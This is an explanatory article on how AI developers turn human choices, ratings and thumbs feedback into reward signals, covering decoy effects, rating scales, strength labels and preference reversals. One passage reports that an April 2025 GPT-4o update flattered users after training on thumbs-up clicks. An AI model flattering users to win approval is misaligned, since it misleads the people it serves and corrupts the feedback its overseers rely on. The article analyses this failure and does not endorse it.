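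Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse and don't already have a firm preference between the two main options. Simonson similarly objected that many of the failed replications had not made it easy to see that the decoy was worse. Both sides agree that the effect occurs with simple numerical options and is fragile with realistic ones.

AI replies are more like the realistic options. An annotator reads paragraphs rather than scores like "accuracy 70, kindness 60", and may not notice that one long reply is worse than another in every way, which suggests a weak attraction effect. But a list of samples from one model could also include a reply and a copy of it with an obvious mistake, which is as clear a decoy as any in the experiments. None of these studies showed lists of AI replies to human annotators, so we can't tell from them how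 large either effect is in the data that developers train on.

Itzhak and colleagues tested the decoy design on language models, which developers often use in place of annotators. Adding a decoy meant to favor the cheaper product made Google's Flan-T5 choose that product 20 percentage points more often. Adding one meant to favor the more expensive product made the model choose that product 18 points less often. The decoys clearly affected the tested models' choices, but not always in the direction predicted for people. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

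### Models in which the list matters

A developer can drop IIA by letting the other options affect each option's appeal. In the model that Seshadri and colleagues propose, a number $u_{yz}$ records how much the presence of $z$ raises or lowers the appeal of $y$:

$$P(y \mid S) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{z \in S,\; z \neq y} u_{yz}\Big)$$

This can fit the story replies on every list. Suppose each reply starts with a weight of 1. When the kind replies, Y and Y′, are on the list, each multiplies X's weight by 2/3 and the other's weight by 1/3. X doesn't change the weight of either. With only X and Y on the list, X has a weight of 2/3 and Y has a weight of 1, so Y wins 60% of the time. With all three, X has a weight of 4/9 and Y and Y′ have weights of 1/3 each, so X wins 40% of the time and Y and Y′ win 30% each.

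Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *DeepHalo* how the effects above fit into this kind of model. A decoy has a positive effect on the option that dominates it, and a near-duplicate has a negative effect on the option it resembles. The compromise effect needs an extra term for pairs of options, because an option becomes the middle one only when the list has another option on each side of it.

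The extra flexibility requires many more free numbers. For 100 responses, Luce's rule has 99 and the model of Seshadri and colleagues has 9,899, although they also offer a compressed version. They also prove that a developer can't determine the effects from lists of a single length. Different sets of effects will explain any number of best-of-four answers equally well but predict different choices from a pair. Mixing list lengths is therefore more useful than collecting more lists of the same length.

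Models that account for the other options on the list predict real choices better than Luce's rule. Seshadri and colleagues analyzed 5,029 commutes and 3,157 shopping trips in the San Francisco Bay Area and rejected IIA (p = 10⁻⁷). Zhang and colleagues fitted a neural network of this kind to the same surveys. On held-out shopping trips, it assigned a typical probability of about 22% to the option the traveler chose, compared with 18% for Luce's rule. Nearly all the improvement came from the effects of single options and pairs of options.

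These surveys don't show that the options changed anyone's preferences. They cover many travelers, and differences between people can cause violations of IIA without any context effect. People who have a car as an option may also differ from people who don't.

The right training target depends on why independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails. If it fails because annotators want different things, the developer needs to model the annotators but can treat each person's ranking as fixed. If it fails because the list changes what a person wants, the same reply has different scores on different lists, and the developer has to decide which list's scores to train on. A chatbot user usually sees a single reply rather than a list. This choice doesn't arise under Luce's rule, which assumes that a reply has the same score on every list.

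### What longer lists offer in return

Longer lists provide more information per question. A choice between two replies gives at most one bit, the best of four gives at most two, and a full ranking of four gives up to about 4.6, since there are 24 possible orders. But much of an annotator's time goes into reading. Four replies read as two separate pairs also provide up to two bits, and eight replies provide up to four bits as four pairs but only three as a single best-of-eight choice. Picking one winner from a long list therefore gives no more information per reply read than comparing pairs, though ranking the list can.

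Longer lists can also provide information that pairs can't. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that, under certain conditions on people's preferences, best-of-three choices are enough to recover essentially the whole pattern of preferences in a population. Pairs aren't enough, which is also why a developer generally needs rankings of three or more options to detect groups of annotators who want different things. In the story example, the sign of such groups is that Y′ takes all its votes from Y and none from X. Luce's rule doesn't allow this pattern, so a developer who fits that rule discards some of the most useful information from the longer list.

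Asking for the second-best reply as well would recover some of the lost information. With three replies, one more click gives a full ranking. A ranking still can't record circular preferences, but the extra click from the 60 annotators who wanted a kind reply is enough to put Y back ahead of X.

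## Ratings: equal steps and a shared scale

Decoys and near-duplicates have no effect on an annotator who sees one reply at a time and gives it a Likert rating, say from 1 to 7. The annotator has to report a level instead of an order, and the developer has to decide how large a difference one point represents.

### From a rating to a reward

The usual reward model for ratings simply predicts the number. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the version that Nvidia uses. If an annotator gave response $y$ a rating of $h$, the loss is

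$$\big(r(x,y) - h\big)^2$$

Over many ratings of the same response, this loss is lowest when the score equals their average.

Averaging ratings treats every step on the scale as the same size. Suppose everyone gives one reply a 4, while another gets a 7 from 60% of annotators and a 1 from the other 40%, who think it harmful. The averages are 4.0 and 4.6, so the divisive reply scores higher. But if annotators regard the step from 2 down to 1 as five times as large as the other steps, a 1 should count as −3. The divisive reply then averages 3.0 and loses, even though the order of the seven labels is unchanged.

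In reinforcement learning, the spacing between ratings affects the trained model, so ratings of 6, 5 and 3 for replies X, Y and Z have a different effect from ratings of 7, 5 and 4, even though both sets rank the replies in the same order.

Like rankings, ratings can't record a cycle, because $h_X > h_Z > h_Y$ rules out $h_Y > h_X$. If the annotator with circular preferences rates each reply by its average score for accuracy, kindness and brevity, all three replies average 2 out of 3 and get the same rating. The developer then can't tell from the data that her preferences were circular. Ratings also impose completeness, because someone who finds X and Y incomparable still has to give each a number.

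### One scale for every prompt

A rating also has to mean the same thing for a poem as for a bug fix. *HelpSteer2* (2024) presents this as an advantage of reward models trained on ratings. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is better than one that scores 2 on another, which needn't be true of Bradley–Terry scores. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how high one prompt's scores are relative to another's.

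In theory, adding a constant to every score for a prompt does no harm in reinforcement learning. It multiplies $e^{r/\beta}$ by the same factor for each response, and the factor cancels because the probabilities must add up to 1. The constant does matter when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones as training examples.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how much the shared scale helps with that task. They trained small reward models on HelpSteer, an earlier Nvidia dataset with ratings from 0 to 4. Every version learned the differences between responses to the same prompt. One also learned each prompt's average rating, another learned averages shuffled among prompts, and a third learned no averages. Each version then selected the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. For the larger of two model sizes, learning the true averages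 produced a selection rated 0.12 points higher than learning none. The version without averages was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, getting 76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%.

Models trained on pairs seem to learn some of this information anyway. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score from the scores of six published reward models, all six made worse selections, and the two that worsened most had been trained on pairs. So although the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain the prompt-level part of the score, what neural networks learn there isn't just noise.

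These experiments used ratings to judge the selections, so they show that a prompt's average rating is partly predictable. They can't show that a 4 for a poem expresses as much approval as a 4 for a bug fix, because annotators may be stricter about code.

### Two annotators who agree on every ranking

Ana and Ben both think X is better than Y and Y is better than Z. Ana is generous with points and Ben is strict.

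| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's rating | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben's rating | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average if both rate everything | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Average if Ben rates X and Z, and Ana rates Y and Z | 4 | 6 | 3 |

In the last row, Y scores two points higher than X, although neither annotator prefers Y. This error is possible in real datasets. In the HelpSteer data that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used, each response had a rating from only one annotator.

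Since both annotators rated Z, the developer could notice that Ana rated it four points higher than Ben did. Relative to each annotator's own rating of Z, X is three points higher and Y is one point higher, which restores the order. This correction assumes that Ana and Ben differ by a constant. If one of them also spreads ratings more widely, the developer can't detect that from a single shared reply.

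A developer might instead discard the numbers and keep each annotator's ranking, but that wastes information even if every annotator's scale is distorted in an unknown way. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) presents estimators that use the scores and always outperform any method that uses only the rankings. Ana and Ben's scores illustrate how this is possible. If a coin flip decides who rates X and who rates Y, X gets a 4 and Y a 6 half the time, and X gets a 7 and Y a 3 the other half. X either trails by two or leads by four, so the reply with the higher score is more likely to be the better one when the gap is wide. The rankings contain no information here because each annotator rates only one reply.

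Generous and strict annotators balance out only if each reply gets enough of them, chosen at random. If a company sends code to strict engineers and poems to generous generalists, its poems will look better than its code no matter how many ratings it buys.

Differences in strictness can even be useful. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) models users who agree on the order of $n$ items and approve of each item whose quality exceeds a personal threshold. A user separates two items only if the threshold falls between them. If everyone had the same threshold, their ratings would only divide the items into two groups. With varied thresholds that the developer doesn't know, a nearly perfect ranking takes on the order of $n^2$ users, whereas about $n \log n$ comparisons would be enough. For 100 replies, that means 10,000 users or roughly 660 comparisons,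 ignoring constant factors. Since users in this model make no mistakes and agree on the order, the difference comes entirely from the coarse scale and the unknown thresholds.

### Response styles

Psychologists call habits like Ana's and Ben's response styles. *Validity of Three IRT Models* lists four main ones: the tendencies to agree, to disagree, to choose the ends of the scale, and to choose the middle. Like personality traits, they are stable over time and consistent across questionnaires. *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles* describes a scale from 0 to 4 on which someone with an extreme style favors 0 and 4, while someone with a mild style stays between 1 and 3.

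Response styles shift both the average and the spread of a person's ratings, according to *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* The spread affects how much influence each annotator has. Suppose Ana gives X a 7 and Y a 1, while Ben, who disagrees with her, gives X a 3 and Y a 5. X averages 5 and Y averages 3, so Ana's preference prevails because she uses the ends of the scale. She may care more than Ben does, or she may rate everything that way.

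*Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reviews several remedies. Scales with four or six points have no middle, which reduces the effect of response styles but leaves undecided people without a neutral answer. Researchers also standardize ratings, typically by subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. This assumes that everyone rated equally good material and has equally strong feelings. If Ben happened to get worse replies than Ana, standardizing will make them look as good as hers.

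Another approach is to estimate strictness from the data. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, to ratings of hate speech. In this model, the log odds of giving one rating rather than the rating just below it are

$$\theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

where $\theta$ is how hateful the text is, $\delta$ is how hard the survey question is to endorse, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ is the height of that step on the scale. On a scale calibrated to human ratings, every language model tested flagged content more readily than the median human, and models from the same company could differ widely. A developer who mixes human and AI ratings without a correction is therefore mixing different scales.

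### Thresholds in place of equal steps

The Rasch model also drops the assumption of equal steps, because each step has its own height. A more common way to do this is an ordered-threshold model. It treats approval as a hidden continuous quantity, and the rating shows which interval that quantity falls in. *Ordinal Predicted Variable* illustrates the idea with a seven-point scale, which needs six thresholds. If $s(x,y)$ is the score and $\zeta_k$ is the threshold between ratings $k$ and $k+1$,

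$$P(h \le k \mid x, y) = F\big(\zeta_k - s(x,y)\big)$$

Statisticians call this model ordered logit when $F$ is the logistic function $\sigma$, and ordered probit when $F$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The developer estimates the thresholds along with the scores, so the interval for a 2 can be wider than the interval for a 6.

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales. All of the articles that analyzed ordinal data (68, according to *Ordinal Models*) treated the ratings as measurements. They show that this can produce a difference where none exists, hide a real one, or reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ratings doesn't fix this, and researchers who look only at averages can't reliably detect the problem.

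Average ratings can reverse the order of average approval. Suppose hidden approval of a safe reply averages 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, approval of a bold reply averages 6.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the thresholds between ratings are at 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 6.5. If approval follows a normal distribution, the safe reply's average rating is 6.0 and the bold reply's is about 5.75. The bold reply's average drops because its admirers can't rate it above 7, while its critics can still rate it far lower.

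An ordered-probit model can recover the right order of replies, but only if it estimates a separate spread for each reply, which reward models normally don't do. It also uses the normal distribution to define the hidden scale. A developer could stretch part of that scale, change the distribution to match, and predict exactly the same ratings. The model therefore replaces the assumption of equal steps with an assumption about the shape of people's disagreement, which is probably milder but still affects the estimated gaps between replies.

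Equal steps can also return at the end. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on four levels of user satisfaction with a method that doesn't assume uniform intervals. To get one number per response, they then computed

$$R = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(h > k)$$

This is the expected level when the four levels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, also use no thresholds. Their method, which they tested on robotics tasks, takes one example from each rating level and adjusts the scores until their order matches the ratings. They prove that under idealized conditions the solutions are exactly the reward functions that respect this order. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 10, 2, 1 are then equally acceptable, so the ratings no longer determine the gaps between scores.

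### What the size of a difference adds

Some decisions depend on how much better one outcome is than another. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give the example of choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. Someone who knows only that good beats mediocre and mediocre beats catastrophic can't tell which action to take. Kharyal and colleagues point out that ratings can also show that every option is bad, whereas a person comparing two poor options can at best call them equal.

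Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always identify the best model from ordinal comparisons alone. Suppose two models differ on two prompts. Model A gives the right dose of a medicine where model B gives a dangerous one, and B gives the better reply to the user with the short story. Each model wins one comparison. A developer who cares more about doses should choose A, and one who cares more about stories should choose B. Any algorithm that uses only the comparisons picks the same model for both developers, so it fails one of them.

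The theorem matters only when the developer faces a trade-off. If one model could give A's answer about the dose and B's answer about the story, a ranking of the responses to each prompt would be enough. Training seems to involve trade-offs, because the same network produces every response. Whitfill and Slocum tracked a DPO run in which the loss ended higher than it began on 27% of prompts, although some of those increases may have been avoidable.

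Choice frequencies don't always show how much better one response is than another, though a defender of Bradley–Terry could argue that they do. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone prefers a sentence without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the frequencies are almost identical even though the medical choice matters more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any two responses, so the developer never observes a frequency for the pair.

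Ordinary ratings aren't enough for their purpose either, since a response rated 1 out of 5 isn't a fifth as good as one rated 5. They need a unit in which one improvement of size 5 is worth five improvements of size 1, even across different prompts.

#### Measuring improvements in money

Whitfill and Slocum chose money as the unit. Five labelers stated how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's published data and Chatbot Arena. The labelers reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the improvement was valued at 6.34. In another, both answers explained the phrase "nuclear family" accurately, and the improvement was valued at 0.13.

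If $w$ is the amount for replacing $y$ with $y'$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

Whitfill and Slocum built this loss into a version of DPO and compared it with ordinary DPO on the same pairs.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the labeler prefers (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagree (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
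| Favors the preferred response, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, pairs weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows are the most direct test of the theorem. The candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could judge each one as a whole. In the full training run, using the amounts hardly changed how many pairs the model got right but shifted its successes toward pairs that labelers valued more and away from style, as the theory predicts. Those differences are modest, and both models lost nearly all their Arena-Hard contests.

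Using dollars as the scale adds more assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is worth the same to a labeler no matter how much that labeler has already spent, so that amounts can be added. The labelers also didn't have to pay the prices they named. People often name higher prices in that situation, and they may exaggerate more for a medical answer than for a tidier paragraph.

The same dollar amount also means less to a rich labeler than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth but also any real difference in how much labelers care. They avoid part of this problem by treating the goal as one developer's preference instead of a compromise among people. Someone who wanted to represent many users couldn't do that, and would need comparable amounts to escape Arrow's theorem.

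### "Much better" and "slightly better"

Developers can learn how strong a preference is more cheaply by adding a strength label to each comparison. In the dataset that Wang and colleagues released, annotators said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could reject both as invalid but couldn't report a tie. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists three common ways to use such labels. Here $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

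| Method | Loss | Numbers, from the strongest label down |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, from Llama 2 | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaling, from Wang and colleagues | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft labels | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | $p$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

With a margin of 3, the loss treats a chosen response that scores 3 higher than the rejected one as if the two were tied. Soft labels treat "much better" as if 95% of people would make the same choice, which makes the ideal score gap about 2.9. They therefore convert the strength of one person's preference into the share of people who would agree.

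Scaling lets an intense minority outvote a mild majority. Suppose 70% of annotators call X slightly better than Y and 30% call Y much better than X. Ordinary Bradley–Terry puts X ahead by 0.85. If "slightly better" has a weight of 1 and "much better" a weight of 3, Y's supporters count for 0.9 and X's for 0.7, so Y leads by 0.25. That may be the right result, but it assumes that one person's "much better" is worth three of another's "slightly better", and nobody asked the annotators whether it is.

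Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three methods use numbers the developer picked by hand and lack a model of how people choose labels. They propose an ordered-threshold model of the gap between two scores. Suppose, for example, that the thresholds for six labels are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. If X is ahead of Y by 2, annotators call X much better 27% of the time, better 46% and slightly better 15%, and prefer Y the other 12%. Overall, they choose X 88% of the time, exactly as in Bradley–Terry, so the labels add information about the size of the gap without changing the model of the choice. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) notes that merging "better" with "slightly better" discards some of that information.

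On benchmarks that check which response scores higher, the best version of the threshold model beat all three older methods in 7 of 12 comparisons, a small advantage. It was much better than the older methods at predicting the annotators' labels. On 448 held-out pairs, it came within one level of the label 72.5% of the time. The best older method did so 48.7% of the time, even after Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to its scores.

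This model uses one set of thresholds for all annotators, so it assumes that "much better" means the same to Ana as to Ben. Their raw labels might well differ. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on direction and strength at 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They raised it to 0.88 by averaging the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropping pairs on which annotators disagreed too much and pairs whose average rounded to zero. The remaining labels are more consistent partly because the contested pairs were removed.

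Kaufmann and colleagues avoid comparing preference strength across people. They infer strength from how fast someone answers, since quick choices tend to reflect strong preferences. They rank each annotator's comparisons only against others by the same annotator, so that slow readers aren't mistaken for people with weak preferences. In simulations, this method matched Bradley–Terry with 61 to 83% of the data.

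### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating with a single threshold. A thumbs-up for a bug fix that worked and a thumbs-up for calling the user's story brilliant both count as 1. Each shows that the reply was good enough for that user at that moment, not that it was the best available. A writer who sees only the kind reply, Y, may well approve of it without knowing what the accurate reply would have said.

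In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Its training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI called this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

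The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they used the product. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. If users reward flattery with their clicks during training, they will also do so during testing. Replacing thumbs ratings with pairwise comparisons might not have caught the problem, since the tests already included both, and both asked people how they felt about a reply before they could see how its advice worked out.

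Feedback from users also depends on who chooses to give it. Peng and colleagues classified 10,000 follow-up messages from real chatbot conversations and found that 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Some users complained when the chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct about 572 such complaints in a dataset of 186,000 examples. Without this correction, the smaller of their reward models scored the refusal higher on sensitive prompts 28.5% of the time, down from 90.4%.

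Peng and colleagues call these complaints noise, although the users were presumably as dissatisfied as they appeared. Correcting the labels may well be right, but it replaces the users' judgment of a good reply with the developer's.

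## The same responses judged by rating and by comparison

A developer who converts ratings into pairs assumes that an annotator who gave reply X a 5 and reply Y a 4 would also have picked X if she had seen the two side by side. Psychologists call the general assumption procedure invariance, meaning that people rank options in the same order however they are asked. This assumption can fail even when transitivity and completeness hold, because the annotator could rank every reply consistently in each format and still produce two different rankings. No single set of scores could then match both rankings, and the developer's choice of question format would decide which replies count as better.

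### Bets that people choose and bets that they price

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets that they expected people to rank one way when choosing between them and the other way when naming a price for each. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

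In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each of six pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students who had chosen the safe bet later priced the long shot higher 83% of the time. The opposite reversal happened only 6% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that random errors around a single underlying preference couldn't produce these proportions, whatever the error rates. Indifference doesn't explain them either, since students described their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

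A second experiment, with 49 pairs, suggested a cause. The possible loss on each bet strongly affected choices but had no noticeable effect on prices, while the size of the long shot's prize affected prices but not choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people price an attractive bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward, usually by too little. The selling prices in the first experiment fit this account, averaging $3.56 above expected value for long shots and 7 cents below it for safe bets.

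The reversals persisted when people played for real money and could reconsider their answers. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for cash and heard their earlier answers before giving final ones. Eleven still reversed at least once. When the experimenter pressed those 11 to resolve the inconsistency, six readily changed an answer, three did so only after seeing how a money pump could exploit them, and two refused. The effect also appeared among casino patrons in Las Vegas, as Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

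Likert ratings differ from prices, however. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depend mostly on the probabilities. In AI training, the closer parallel to pricing a bet is the dollar amounts that Whitfill and Slocum collected. An annotator asked to price a better answer about a car repair may start from the cost of the repair, because it is already in dollars, and give too little weight to whether the explanation is clear.

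### The main attribute counts for more in a choice

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012, reprinted from 1988) describes a reversal that doesn't depend on gambling. One problem involved two road safety programs. The first would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the second would cut them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two thirds of the people who chose between them picked the program that saved more lives.

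Other participants saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally good. Someone who answers that the programs would be equally good if the first cost $40 million must prefer the second when the first costs $55 million. Only about 4% gave a number that implied a preference for saving more lives.

Tversky and colleagues explain this by letting the weights depend on the task. With two attributes, the value of an option is

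$$V_{\text{task}} = w_{\text{task}}\, a_{\text{main}} + (1 - w_{\text{task}})\, a_{\text{other}}$$

and $w$ is larger when people choose than when they match. One reason may be that "it saves more lives" is enough to justify a choice, while filling in a number forces people to work out a rate of exchange. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) offers a related account, in which the main attribute gets more weight whenever the goal is to tell options apart instead of making them equal.

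Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favored the option with the better main attribute most often when choosing or judging how strongly they preferred one option, less often in ratings, and least often in matching and pricing. Adding "much better" and "slightly better" to a comparison therefore probably doesn't remove this tendency.

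The three replies to the user with the short story show how this could affect training data. For accuracy, kindness and brevity, X scored 3, 2, 1, Y scored 1, 3, 2 and Z scored 2, 1, 3, so an annotator who weighs the three equally rates all the replies the same. Suppose that comparing replies raises the weight on accuracy to a half and leaves a quarter for each of the others. The weighted scores are then 2.25 for X, 2 for Z and 1.75 for Y. Her comparisons now produce a clear ranking with the most accurate reply first, although she hasn't changed her mind about what matters. Guidelines that list accuracy first might strengthen the effect by presenting it as the main attribute.

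### Judged together and judged apart

Changing from comparisons to ratings usually changes both the kind of answer the annotator gives and whether she sees the responses together. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, varied only whether people saw the options together. Students imagined shopping for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the dictionary that looked new tended to offer more, although that difference was weaker.

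Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without something to compare them with. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Seeing the dictionaries together lets students judge the number of entries.

If this is right, telling people what a good value looks like should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One player had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%) but held only five discs, while the other held 20. Half the students also learned that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices that students were willing to pay:

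| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, seen separately | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, seen separately | $222 | $177 |

The order reversed only when students saw one player and didn't know the range.

Another study in the same review is closer to AI feedback because it compares choosing between two options with rating each one alone. Participants considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbor. When they compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. An unequal split looks unfair on its own, but people notice the extra $100 only when they can see the alternative.

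Whether people see bets together or separately may also account for part of the reversal between choosing and pricing them. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004) reports experiments in which people chose or priced bets shown either together or separately. Their preferences depended more on how the bets were shown than on whether they were choosing or pricing. When they saw each bet separately, they favored the riskier one in both tasks.

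Many attributes of an AI response are hard to evaluate when the response is seen alone. Suppose one answer about a medicine lists four side effects in clumsy prose and another lists two in smooth prose. An annotator who sees only one answer can judge the writing but may not know how many side effects the medicine has. An annotator who sees both can easily tell that the second answer leaves some out. Annotators would then give the smoother answer a higher rating but prefer the more complete one when comparing the two.

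A long answer with a visible flaw could be rated lower than a shorter, flawless one when each is judged alone. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favorably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones, but only when they saw the sets separately. The analogy with text isn't exact, because people can ignore broken dishes but may believe a false sentence.

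A developer can make attributes easier to rate by describing or showing examples of poor and excellent responses. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on an unfamiliar exam. Students given no further information rated an applicant who scored 1,100 at 5.1 on average and one who scored 1,400 at 5.8. Among students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. Examples in the guidelines could have a similarly large effect, so whoever picks them partly decides how much each attribute counts.

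### The first test on AI responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) made the first systematic comparison of the two formats on AI responses. They generated answers with Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and collected human judgments of 500 pairs. One group of 13 annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared pairs, and could declare ties but were supposed to do so sparingly. GPT-3.5 judged a much larger set in both formats. The researchers then converted the ratings into a winner or a tie for each pair.

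The paper's main finding is that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time, for both humans and AI. That figure counts a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement.

| | Humans, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
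| Opposite winners, among pairs where both formats gave a winner | 34% | 38% |

So outright reversals were much rarer than 60%, though still common. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time, compared with the half expected from coin flips.

The ties have several causes that have little to do with preference. A seven-point scale is coarse, and about 80% of the ratings were above 4, which left little room for the scores in many pairs to differ. GPT-3.5 was instructed to choose one response, so it could not judge two responses equal. Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie whenever it changed its answer after they swapped the order of the responses, which happened on 47% of pairs.

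The human figures also mix the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement, because different people did the rating and the comparing. As a baseline, Bansal and colleagues report that when four people compared the same pairs, the fourth agreed with the majority verdict of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Verdicts pooled from three people on each side should agree more often than one person agrees with three others, so the format probably has some effect. But much of the 60% would presumably have appeared even if both groups had used the same format.

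The GPT-3.5 results avoid this problem because the same model gave both sets of answers. GPT-4 was somewhat more consistent in a smaller test, where its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs. But changing the format also means changing the model's instructions, and a model's answers can change with the wording for reasons unrelated to its standards.

Bansal and colleagues also had annotators see both responses together and rate each from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings 58% of the time, about as often as comparisons did. Keeping the same scale therefore didn't improve agreement when annotators saw both responses, as Hsee's account would predict. Separate ratings and comparisons also conflicted more on close calls. The human ratings of the two responses differed by 1.58 points on average when the two formats agreed on a winner, and by 1.28 when they produced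 opposite winners. The difference between those averages is small, so the conflicts aren't confined to pairs that hardly differ.

#### Why the annotators disagreed

Some annotators also wrote explanations. In one task, the AI had to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling, with two people in it. Both responses failed. The first asked who was better at peeling an orange, and the second told a rambling story about two people sharing the juice. Two of the three annotators who compared them preferred the story, and one called the first response "kind of boring in comparison." The annotators who rated them separately gave the story 1s and 2s and the first response 4s and a 5. In their explanations, they listed the instructions that the story broke.

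Hsee's hypothesis fits this well. Anyone can check a word limit without a second response, but it's easier to judge how lively a response is next to a dull one. The instructions for raters may also have contributed. They defined a 7 as a response that the annotator couldn't think of a way to improve, which encourages people to start at 7 and subtract points for faults.

One example is not enough to generalize about what each format rewards. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy in comparisons.

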